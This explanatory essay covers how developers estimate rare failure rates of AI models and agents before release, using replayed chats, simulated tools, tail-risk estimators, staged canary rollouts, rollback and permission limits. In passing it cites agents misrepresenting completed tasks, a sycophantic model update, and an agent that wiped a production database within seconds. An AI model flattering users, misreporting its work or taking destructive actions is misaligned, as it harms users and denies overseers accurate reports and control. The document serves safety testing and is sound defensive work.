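Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's traffic can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations that volunteers contributed to WildChat in 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in six categories linked to agents' work, such as misrepresenting completed tasks. Old chats are a reasonable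 substitute for ordinary conversation but a poor one for tasks that few people gave to chatbots in 2023.

### Why agents are harder to replay

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result affects what it does next. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. They therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

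This simulator could read the original session, search a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and look things up through read-only connections. It could also run commands in an isolated container with a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

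This is strong evidence about typical sessions but much weaker evidence about catastrophic ones. The original session is most useful when the new agent does roughly what the old one did, which is no longer the case once the new agent starts deleting things. Because the container really runs commands, it should reveal an agent that deletes its home directory. An agent that wipes a production database through a cloud provider is harder to test, because the simulator has to invent the provider's reply. Even with perfect tools, 120,000 clean sessions would only put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 40,000.

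In the chat experiments, the new model also writes only one answer per conversation. It continues from messages the user wrote to the old model, and no user replies to its answer. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, which is reassuring about common misbehaviour. However, some rare failures need several turns to develop. One example is the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning after an hour of inactivity. A replay that rebuilt each conversation from a complete record and asked for one answer would have bypassed the faulty code.

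### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure at the simulation's limit of one in 200,000 would occur 12,500 times a day. Developers therefore need to estimate rates too low to measure by counting.

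Testers can gain evidence about rare failures without exposing users because language models choose their words partly at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it next time. Testers can measure that chance even when the first answer was harmless, and it is much higher for some requests than for others.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They calculate the failure probability *p* of each query in a small test set, then convert it into a score:

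ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at high scores:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* (which is negative) and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, they set *S*(ψ) equal to 1/*n* and solve for ψ:

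ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

Converting back gives the failure probability of the most dangerous query to expect among *n*:

*p*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*)))

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *p* by the same factor. For example, if the most dangerous query in 100 fails once in a million attempts and the most dangerous in 1,000 fails once in 100,000, the base-10 logarithm of *p* goes from −6 to −5, a factor of 5/6. Applying that factor three more times gives −2.89 for a million queries, so the most dangerous of them should fail about once in 780 attempts.

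For an operator, the more useful number is the chance of at least one failure anywhere. If the *n* queries have failure probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and the model answers each once, this chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues estimate it by drawing most of the probabilities from the test set and the highest ones from the fitted line.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They calculated how likely Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer to each request. This took a single pass through the model per request, so they could make forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compare them with the actual highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

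The forecast maximum was within a factor of ten of the true maximum in 72% of cases, and in 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Large misses raised the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 queries, were wrong by an average factor of 20.

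That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that would happen thousands of times a day from one that would happen once a year, but not to choose between two similar versions. Predicting one exact sentence is also easier than predicting harm in general, which can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would fail in more than half of its attempts.

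Generating many answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so it helps to know which queries to sample repeatedly. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 test prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, the unsafe share was 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts produced at least one. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but missed about half of the prompts that failed within 150 answers.

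The researchers then ranked the apparently safe prompts by their risk of failure, as predicted from each prompt's wording and meaning. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the failures that later appeared, 2.54 times as many as a random tenth would. For Gemma 3n E4B, another small model, the top tenth contained 1.87 times as many.

### Importance sampling

An older technique, importance sampling, makes the failure common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model answers a particular request harmfully once in a million attempts. The tester alters the model so that it does so once in ten, and draws 1,000 answers, of which about 100 are harmful. Each of those was 100,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, so each counts as 0.00001 of a failure. The estimated rate is

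100 × 0.00001 / 1,000 = 0.000001

This estimate has a standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million answers to match it.

The estimate may be wrong if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose 80% of the original's harmful answers take a form that the altered model produces 9.9% of the time, and the other 20% take a form that it produces once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing the second form, which makes the estimate 20% too low. If the second form does appear once, that answer counts as 0.02 of a failure, which is enough to raise the estimate to about 21 times the true rate. The method is right on average, but a single run may be far off without any sign of the error in the sample.

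Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this method to five open models. They alter each model by activation steering, which adds numbers to its internal state to make harmful answers more likely. To keep the altered model close to the original, they mix the two models' predictions or use the altered model only for the beginning of an answer. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

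The gain is much smaller than in the invented example, partly because the researchers had to test the method on failures common enough to confirm with 10,000 plain samples per query. Their tests don't show how well it works on one-in-a-billion failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outside testers don't.

Their results show why one answer per query is weak evidence. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but it answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts. A harmless-looking paraphrase also raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer one demeaning request from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An operator with a precise estimate for one wording may therefore know very little about what happens when thousands of users phrase the request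 in their own way.

### Copying the answers that look dangerous

Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model unchanged but generates more continuations of answers that look dangerous partway through. Suppose 100 half-finished answers each represent 1% of the probability, and two of them look dangerous. The tester replaces those two with 50 copies that each represent 0.04%, and reduces the other 98 to 50 that each represent 1.96%. The model then finishes all 100, and the tester estimates the probability of harm by adding up the percentages for the harmful answers. The total probability stays the same throughout, so the estimate is right on average even if the tester chose the dangerous-looking answers poorly.

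A poor choice of grouping makes the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a tiny story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation 1.24 times in 100,000. Their best configuration grouped partial stories first by the model's internal state and later by a toxicity score, and was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

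Even the best configuration gave estimates with a standard deviation of 2.0 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate being estimated. Each run used 14,336 stories, and plain sampling of that many would find no toxic story 84% of the time. The method therefore improves on plain sampling, but an operator would have to average many runs.

Its more distinctive advantage is that the samples remain usable if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened their definition of toxicity after a run, one configuration's new estimate was off by 1.2%. Angell's method underestimated the new rate by 58% because it had concentrated on the old kind of failure. Operators often discover after an incident that they had defined harm too narrowly, so reusing the samples could save a lot of repeated testing.

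### Exaggerating the difference between two versions

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from two versions of the same model, before and after safety training. For every possible next word, they calculate how much the training changed its log-probability. They then apply that change in reverse, going past the original model until the failure becomes common. If *p*₀ is the original model's probability for a word, *p*₁ is the safer version's and α is the degree of exaggeration, the altered probability is proportional to

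*p*₀ × (*p*₀ / *p*₁)^α

Setting α to −1 gives the safer version of the model, 0 gives the original, and positive values move further away from the safer version. In the main example, the flaw is comparing two secret passwords with code whose running time can leak information. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) had this flaw.

The logarithm of the failure rate often changes roughly linearly with α, so the method estimates the slope at one point and extends the line back. It calculates the slope from the word probabilities of the failed answers, without measuring a second point. If each one-unit decrease in α cut the failure rate fivefold, lowering α from 4.5 to −1 would take the rate from 12% to about 1.7 in 100,000. If the reduction were only fourfold per unit, the rate would be 5.9 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on the estimate.

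In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Each batch required about 1,000 graded answers, while direct counting could require hundreds of thousands. In the simpler tests, the method also generated about 2,600 ungraded answers per case to find a suitable α. Because of these extra answers, the saving is smaller than the difference in graded answers when grading is cheap, but it is very large when humans do the grading.

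The tests also confirm the weakness of importance sampling. On one longer programming task, the exaggerated sample contained none of the failures seen in direct counting. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, while the straight line's estimate was only 31% too high. The straight line also produced some large errors, including one estimate eight times too low. When the exaggerated sample contained nearly all the real forms of failure, importance sampling was usually more accurate than the straight line.

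An operator comparing an old and a new version has the two models this method needs. To look for a failure that the new version introduces, the operator would exaggerate the change from the old version to the new one. The published tests are only indirect evidence for this use because they mostly examine training that should make a failure rarer, and they use one small model and short pieces of code.

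For even lower rates, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from physics. They repeatedly cut an answer at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and favour rewrites with more of the target property. They then combine runs that favour the property to different degrees to reconstruct the original distribution. With the same number of generated words, they reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. They looked for unusually hard-to-read stories from a tiny model, not safety failures. The method also needs a property that varies by degree, so to use it for a failure such as deleting a database, a tester would have to devise a measure of how close the model came to doing so.

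### What these estimates assume

All of these methods require someone to specify the failure in advance, or at least a detector that recognises it. OpenAI's audit for new misbehaviour relaxes this requirement, but it still depends on a model detecting the problem. If OpenAI had replayed conversations using the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 and assessed the responses only with the evaluations it had at the time, the update would probably still have passed.

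They also assume that past inputs resemble future ones. Jones and colleagues test only changes in the number of queries, not the kind of queries, and warn that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications for it. A more capable version can also change what users ask for. If a coding agent gains the ability to manage cloud servers, no recorded conversation will include a request to do so. Williams and colleagues recommend separate tests for such cases. For other rare failures, they suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards.

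Finally, the forecasts assume a regular tail, in which moderately dangerous inputs provide information about extremely dangerous ones. This is plausible for a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which weakens gradually as the wording changes. The assumption fails for a fault with a sharp trigger. Until Google's quota-checking program received a policy with blank fields, every input had a failure probability of exactly zero, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Faults in ordinary software usually have sharp triggers, so these estimators are mainly useful for language models and other systems with random outputs.

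### What a canary still adds

A canary uses real tools, so when an agent changes a customer record, the database changes and a later step may fail because of it. The agent also encounters real permissions, time limits and half-finished transactions, which no one has to think of simulating. Real users respond to the new version's answers. They may follow bad advice, ask a question the old version would never have prompted, or leave a session idle.

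Users also notice failures that graders don't check for. In replay, the same bad answer can appear a thousand times without anyone recognising it.

The two kinds of evidence work best in sequence, with replay first because it is harmless. Suppose again that the new version has a 10% chance of containing the one-in-a-million defect, and that replay can reproduce 60% of such defects. A replay long enough to find nearly all of those, and which finds nothing, lowers the chance of a defect to

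(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

The one-day canary alone would have lowered the figure only to 9.1%. However, more replay can't reduce the 4.3%, because the remaining defects involve conditions that replay does not reproduce. One clean canary day after the replay would lower it to 3.9%, and thirty clean days would lower it to 0.2%. An operator who has already replayed millions of ordinary requests should therefore fill the canary with traffic that replay handles badly, such as long sessions and tasks in which the agent changes real data.

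## Limiting harm when the canary cannot detect the failure

Even after a long replay and a clean canary, a new version may contain a severe fault that nobody has seen. The canary still limits the harm from that fault while it runs, because few users have the new version. This protection doesn't depend on statistical power, but it ends when the version is promoted. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists two separate benefits of gradual release: the developer has more time to notice problems, and the problems that surface do less harm.

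### Expected harm before a rollback

The expected number of failures before the operator stops a release is

*p* × daily traffic × share × days until the operator stops it

Suppose a new version fails 1% of requests on the service with 10 million requests a day, and the operator stops it after an hour. About 4,200 requests fail in that hour at full release, compared with 42 in a 1% canary. Google describes the same proportional saving, and assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. That assumption is reasonable here, because 42 failures in an hour are plenty to compare the versions.

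The assumption does not hold for the one-in-a-million failure, which takes 10 days on average to appear in a canary that receives 1% of traffic. An instant rollback would limit the harm to one failure, whatever the canary's share of traffic.

In practice, somebody has to recognise the failure, trace it to the new version and roll back. If this takes *R* days, the expected total is

1 + *p* × daily traffic × share × *R*

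The table applies this to the one-in-a-million failure, assuming that the share stays the same until the rollback.

| Time from first failure to rollback | Failures at full release | Failures at a 25% share | Failures at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 11 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 week | 71 | 18.5 | 1.7 |

A small share is therefore most useful for failures that people are slow to recognise, such as those discovered only through complaints. If a rule check detects a deletion immediately and triggers a rollback within minutes, the size of the share makes almost no difference to the harm from this fault.

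Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes a programme that works on both factors. Its goals were to detect problems earlier in a deployment, speed up automatic and manual fixes, and build isolation boundaries that limit how much a fault can affect.

### A release in three stages

Many operators increase the new version's share of traffic in steps. Suppose the service sends it 1% of traffic on the first day, 5% on the second and 25% on the third, then releases it to everyone. The table gives the chance that the one-in-a-million failure has occurred at least once.

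| Stage | Requests in the stage | Total requests so far | Chance of having seen the failure | Chance that it first occurs in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for a day | 100,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 5% for a day | 500,000 | 600,000 | 45% | 36% |
| 25% for a day | 2.5 million | 3.1 million | 95.5% | 50% |

The 25% stage receives 81% of the requests, so it contributes most to the chance of detecting the failure. Three days at 1% would have given only a 26% chance.

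If the response is slow, the new version's share of traffic may increase before anyone recognises the failure. For example, if the first failure occurs at noon on the third day and the rollback takes 24 hours, the new version has all the traffic for the last 12 hours. The next table includes this effect, on the assumption that each rollback comes one day after the first failure and that the release continues on schedule until then.

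| Release plan | Chance of a failure before full release | Average failures before rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 0% | 11 |
| 1% for a day, then everyone | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1%, 5% and 25% for a day each | 95.5% | 4.4 |
| The same, with a second day at 1% | 95.9% | 4.1 |
| The same, with a second day at 25% | 99.6% | 3.0 |

A one-day canary followed by full release offers almost no protection against this fault. The three stages reduce expected harm by more than half, and an extra day is over four times as useful at 25% as at 1%.

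### Longer stages at larger shares

These figures suggest keeping the first stage short and the last stage before full release long. The first stage protects users against common faults, which show up within minutes or hours. The last stage should run for at least as long as the operator usually takes to recognise a severe failure. Otherwise, traffic increases before the reports arrive. If a fault has a delayed trigger, such as an hour of inactivity, the early stages also need to last long enough for the trigger to occur.

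Common practice is often the reverse. In the Amazon rules that Graphite quotes, the minimum wait falls from 12 hours after the first group of regions to between two and four hours after each later one. The shorter waits have some justification, because a larger stage collects requests faster. On the large service, 12 hours at 5% supplies 250,000 requests and three hours at 25% supplies 312,500. But three hours is too short to catch a failure that users report the next day.

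Under LinkedIn's *SQR* framework, an experiment that has completed its week at a 50% share should raise no further concerns about users. Any later stages only check that the servers can handle the load, and should take a day or less. For the one-in-a-million failure, this confidence is justified if the detector works, because a week at 50% would contain 35 such failures on average. But a failure that affects one request in 100 million would have only a 30% chance of appearing during that week.

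*SQR* also warns that a long stage at a small share can cost more than a short one at a large share. In its example, a new feature reduces revenue by 1%. Running it at a 10% share for two weeks costs 1.4% of a day's revenue and is not enough to detect the loss, whereas running it at 50% for two days costs 1% and is enough. A larger share also gives the same evidence about rare failures sooner, and better evidence if the failures cluster in particular users.

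### Monitoring after full release

Some faults will first cause harm after everyone has the new version. A failure that affects one request in 10 million has a 27% chance of appearing during the three stages. The other 73% of the time, it first occurs after full release, on average a day later. In a service with 10,000 requests a day, the new version would handle only 3,100 requests across the three stages. The chance that even the one-in-a-million failure would appear among them is 0.3%, so for small services, almost all the evidence comes from monitoring after full release.

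By the 3/*p* rule, a failure that happens once a day at full traffic has a 95% chance of appearing within three days, and one that happens once a week has the same chance within three weeks. The operator should keep the detectors running and the old version ready for at least that long, plus the time it usually takes to recognise a failure. With weekly releases, several newer versions may depend on the faulty one after three weeks.

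Separating the parts of a system makes rollback easier. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an AI assistant that its developers first tested by replay, then gave a little live traffic with immediate fallback to the old system, and then released by region and language. They could return to the old system throughout the migration. They also log the planning model, the answer generator, the tool calls and the final checks separately, so that they can roll back only the faulty part. They release new versions every week and can replace the generator without changing the planner.

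### Whether the rollback will work

A rollback can cause errors. If the new version has saved customer records in a format the old version cannot read, restoring the old version may break the service. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Amazon prepares for a rollback before every deployment and verifies that every revision is backward compatible, meaning engineers can withdraw it without causing errors or losing existing functions.

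Rolling back an AI agent involves restoring more, because the agent may have changed its own memory or used new tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends testing the whole recovery procedure in advance, including the old configuration, tool versions, routing and any conversion of stored memory. A candidate should also have an explicit stop condition and a named authority to stop it.

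Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested staged upgrades with rollback on a simulated robot. Rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which the new version's behaviour drifted after activation. This result from one simulation is weak evidence about web services, but even occasional rollback failures can greatly increase the harm. Suppose a rollback takes an hour and works 80% of the time, and otherwise engineers need three days to write a fix. Stopping the fault then takes 15 hours on average, nearly all of it due to the failed rollbacks. At full traffic, the one-in-a-million failure would occur about six more times on average before it was stopped, compared with 0.4 times if every rollback worked.

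Developers can't roll back a release once other people have downloaded the model's weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* suggests that developers offer a model through a hosted service, where they can update or withdraw every copy, before they consider publishing its weights.

### Setting the pace by a risk budget

An operator can decide how much harm to accept and adjust the pace of the release based on the results, instead of fixing the shares in advance. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) developed a method that expands a release as quickly as possible, up to 50% of users, while limiting the risk of a large loss. The loss is the difference between users' outcomes with the new version and the outcomes they would have had with the old one, added up over the whole release. The method has to estimate this loss because each user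 has only one version at a time.

The operator supplies a budget *B* for the total loss, an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it, and a prior for the average outcome under each version. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide δ among the stages. For 10 equal stages and δ = 5%, each stage may have a 0.51% chance of exceeding the budget.
2. Update the estimated averages, and the uncertainty about them, using the results of all earlier stages.
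3. Predict the total loss, including earlier stages, if the next stage contains *m* users. Under the method's assumptions, the prediction is a bell curve whose centre and width depend on *m*.
4. Choose the largest *m*, up to half of the available users, for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within the stage's allowance. If no number is small enough, give the new version to nobody.

The fourth step only requires solving a quadratic equation. In the simulations, each stage has 500 users, the budget is 500 units and δ is 5%. The prior gives both versions the same average but with a variance of 100 for each, and individual outcomes have a variance of 10. With the risk divided equally, the first stage must satisfy

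2.57 × √(200*m*² + 20*m*) ≤ 500

The term 200*m*² represents doubt about the averages, and 20*m* represents differences between users. The largest whole number *m* that fits is 13, so the release starts with 13 of the 500 users. As results arrive, the doubt about the averages shrinks, and the release of a good version can expand quickly. An operator can also reserve part of the budget for later stages, which helps if engineers expect to improve the feature during the release.

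Li and colleagues prove that the chance of exceeding the budget is at most δ if outcomes are independent and follow the assumed normal distributions. They simulated 5,000 releases for each type of outcome. About 1.2% exceeded the budget when outcomes were normally distributed, and the rate was similar when outcomes were correlated, binary or heavy-tailed. The method failed when the new version became steadily worse from stage to stage, because it set the size of each stage using results from earlier stages, when the harm was milder.

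### Why the budget fails for rare, huge losses

A rare catastrophe causes the same problem even if the new version never changes. Suppose each severe failure causes 10,000 units of harm, the budget is still 500, and the failure affects one request in a million. There is a 90.5% chance that the first 100,000 requests contain no failure. Their average and variance then look harmless, so the method expands the release, and the first failure causes 20 times the harm the budget allows. The possibility of such a failure adds 100 to the true variance of each outcome, ten times the ordinary variance, but the sample variance doesn't include this increase until a failure occurs.

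To keep the chance of a failure at or below 5%, an operator who knew the failure rate would have to stop after about 51,000 requests. But a 95% chance of detecting the fault requires three million requests. When a single failure exceeds the harm budget, no release can meet both requirements, because detecting the fault requires a failure.

Li and colleagues provide a more cautious version that allows any measure of loss and any distribution of outcomes. For the stage allowance above, its probability bound requires a safety margin of about 14 standard deviations instead of 2.57. The larger margin slows the release considerably, but the operator still has to include the catastrophe in the prior, since clean results can't supply it.

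*SQR* can also miss rare failures. It multiplies the relative change in a metric by the proportion of traffic that the feature affects and by the share of users who have the new version, then compares the result with a tolerance. Minimum values for the last two factors prevent a very harmful feature from passing just because few people have it. However, a one-in-a-million failure barely changes an average metric, so the calculated risk is still close to zero.

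In the stages below 50%, *SQR* also recommends expansion if its sequential test is still undecided after seven days. This is sensible for ordinary metrics, because a large effect would probably have appeared by then. But a rare severe failure would still have a 50% chance of not appearing in seven days at a 1% share.

### Weighing delay against harm

Holding back a new version also causes harm if that version fixes faults in the old one. Brooker (2022) notes that deployment can improve a system but can also introduce flaws, and Google points out that quicker releases bring bug fixes to users sooner. Delaying a security patch, for example, gives attackers more time to exploit the old version.

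For a simple rule, let *q* be the chance that the new version has a severe defect, *a* the number of failures that one more day of staging would avoid if it does, and *c* the cost of one such failure. Let *v* be the daily cost of leaving everyone on the old version. An extra day at share *s* is worthwhile if

*q* × *a* × *c* > (1 − *s*) × *v*

In the three-stage release with a one-day response, a second day at 25% reduces the average number of failures from 4.4 to 3.0, so *a* is 1.4. If *q* is 10%, the extra day is worthwhile if the old version's faults cause less harm than one equally severe failure every five days. A second day at 1% avoids only 0.3 failures, so it is worthwhile only if the old version's faults cause less harm than about one such failure a month. If the new version fixes a fault that causes one severe failure a week, the operator should extend the 25% stage but not the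 1% stage.

If the old fault causes two severe failures a day, even the original schedule is too slow. Compared with immediate release, it prevents an average of 0.66 failures from the possible new fault but allows 5.4 more from the old one. The operator should then shorten the stages to a few hours, which still protects most users from a new fault that occurs often.

The value of *c* depends on both how severe a failure is and how reversible it is. A deletion that engineers can reverse from a backup within an hour may do a hundredth as much harm as a permanent one, so it justifies correspondingly less delay. Testing the backups before release often costs less than running a canary for another month.

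Nobody knows *q* precisely, so the rule is most useful for comparing plans. An organisation can also define risk tiers in advance, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests. A change of wording might need only a short canary, while a change to financial permissions might need a longer one and human approval. Fixing the tier before the tests prevents a team from relaxing the requirements after seeing good results.

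Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, give an encouraging result about delay for models that improve as they train on more data. They plan when to replace each model so that the expected number of harmful updates stays within a budget. In their model, the chance that an update is worse than the version it replaces depends on the average improvement per period μ, the random variation σ and the waiting time *h*:

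Φ(−μ√*h* / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. If μ and σ are equal, a 5% risk requires a wait of 2.7 periods and a 0.1% risk requires 9.5. The update is 50 times safer for three and a half times the wait. But Zhou and colleagues call an update harmful only if it lowers average performance, so a version that helps most users and wipes one customer's database would probably count as safe.

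### Limiting what an agent can do

If even one failure is unacceptable, no choice of traffic shares is good enough, because a canary with full permissions detects a harmful action only after it has happened. A 1% canary delays an agent's first deletion of a production database, but the affected customer still loses the whole database. An operator can prevent the loss by giving the agent credentials that don't allow deletion, or by keeping deleted data recoverable for 30 days. Both measures work from the first request and at any share of traffic.

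*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* extends such limits to a canary's data, running time and number of tool calls. Splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but the paper suggests shadow operation or human approval for one that changes records or starts external processes.

Permission limits can also improve detection by allowing a larger canary without more harm. Suppose a reviewer must approve every deletion and rejects 90% of the harmful ones. If the agent attempts one harmful deletion a day on average in a canary with 10% of traffic, 0.1 a day get through. A 1% canary without review causes the same average harm, but it has only a 9.5% chance of revealing the fault in a day, compared with 63% for the 10% canary. The larger canary has this advantage only if the operator records each rejected attempt as a failure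 of the new version.

Approving every action is impractical for long tasks, but few actions may need it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if an agent makes 10 tool calls per request, approving only the irreversible ones would mean about eight approvals per 100 requests instead of 1,000. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures rely on a model's classification of each call, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated.

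People also approve actions less carefully as they gain experience, or stop approving them individually. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many were still paying attention. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every step. That is persuasive for tasks that go wrong gradually, but the agent that wiped PocketOS's database took nine seconds, too little time to rely on someone interrupting it, so irreversible actions need to be blocked or require approval beforehand.

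A developer can also limit who is exposed to failures by releasing the model to its own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed unwanted actions that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after adding safeguards.

Permission limits make an agent less useful, and a canary under tight limits provides little evidence about how the agent will behave without them. Removing a limit therefore needs its own staged release, even if the model has not changed. The limits also don't prevent harmful advice, because a chatbot needs no special permission to write it. To limit that harm, the operator has to check answers before users see them or hand risky conversations to a person.
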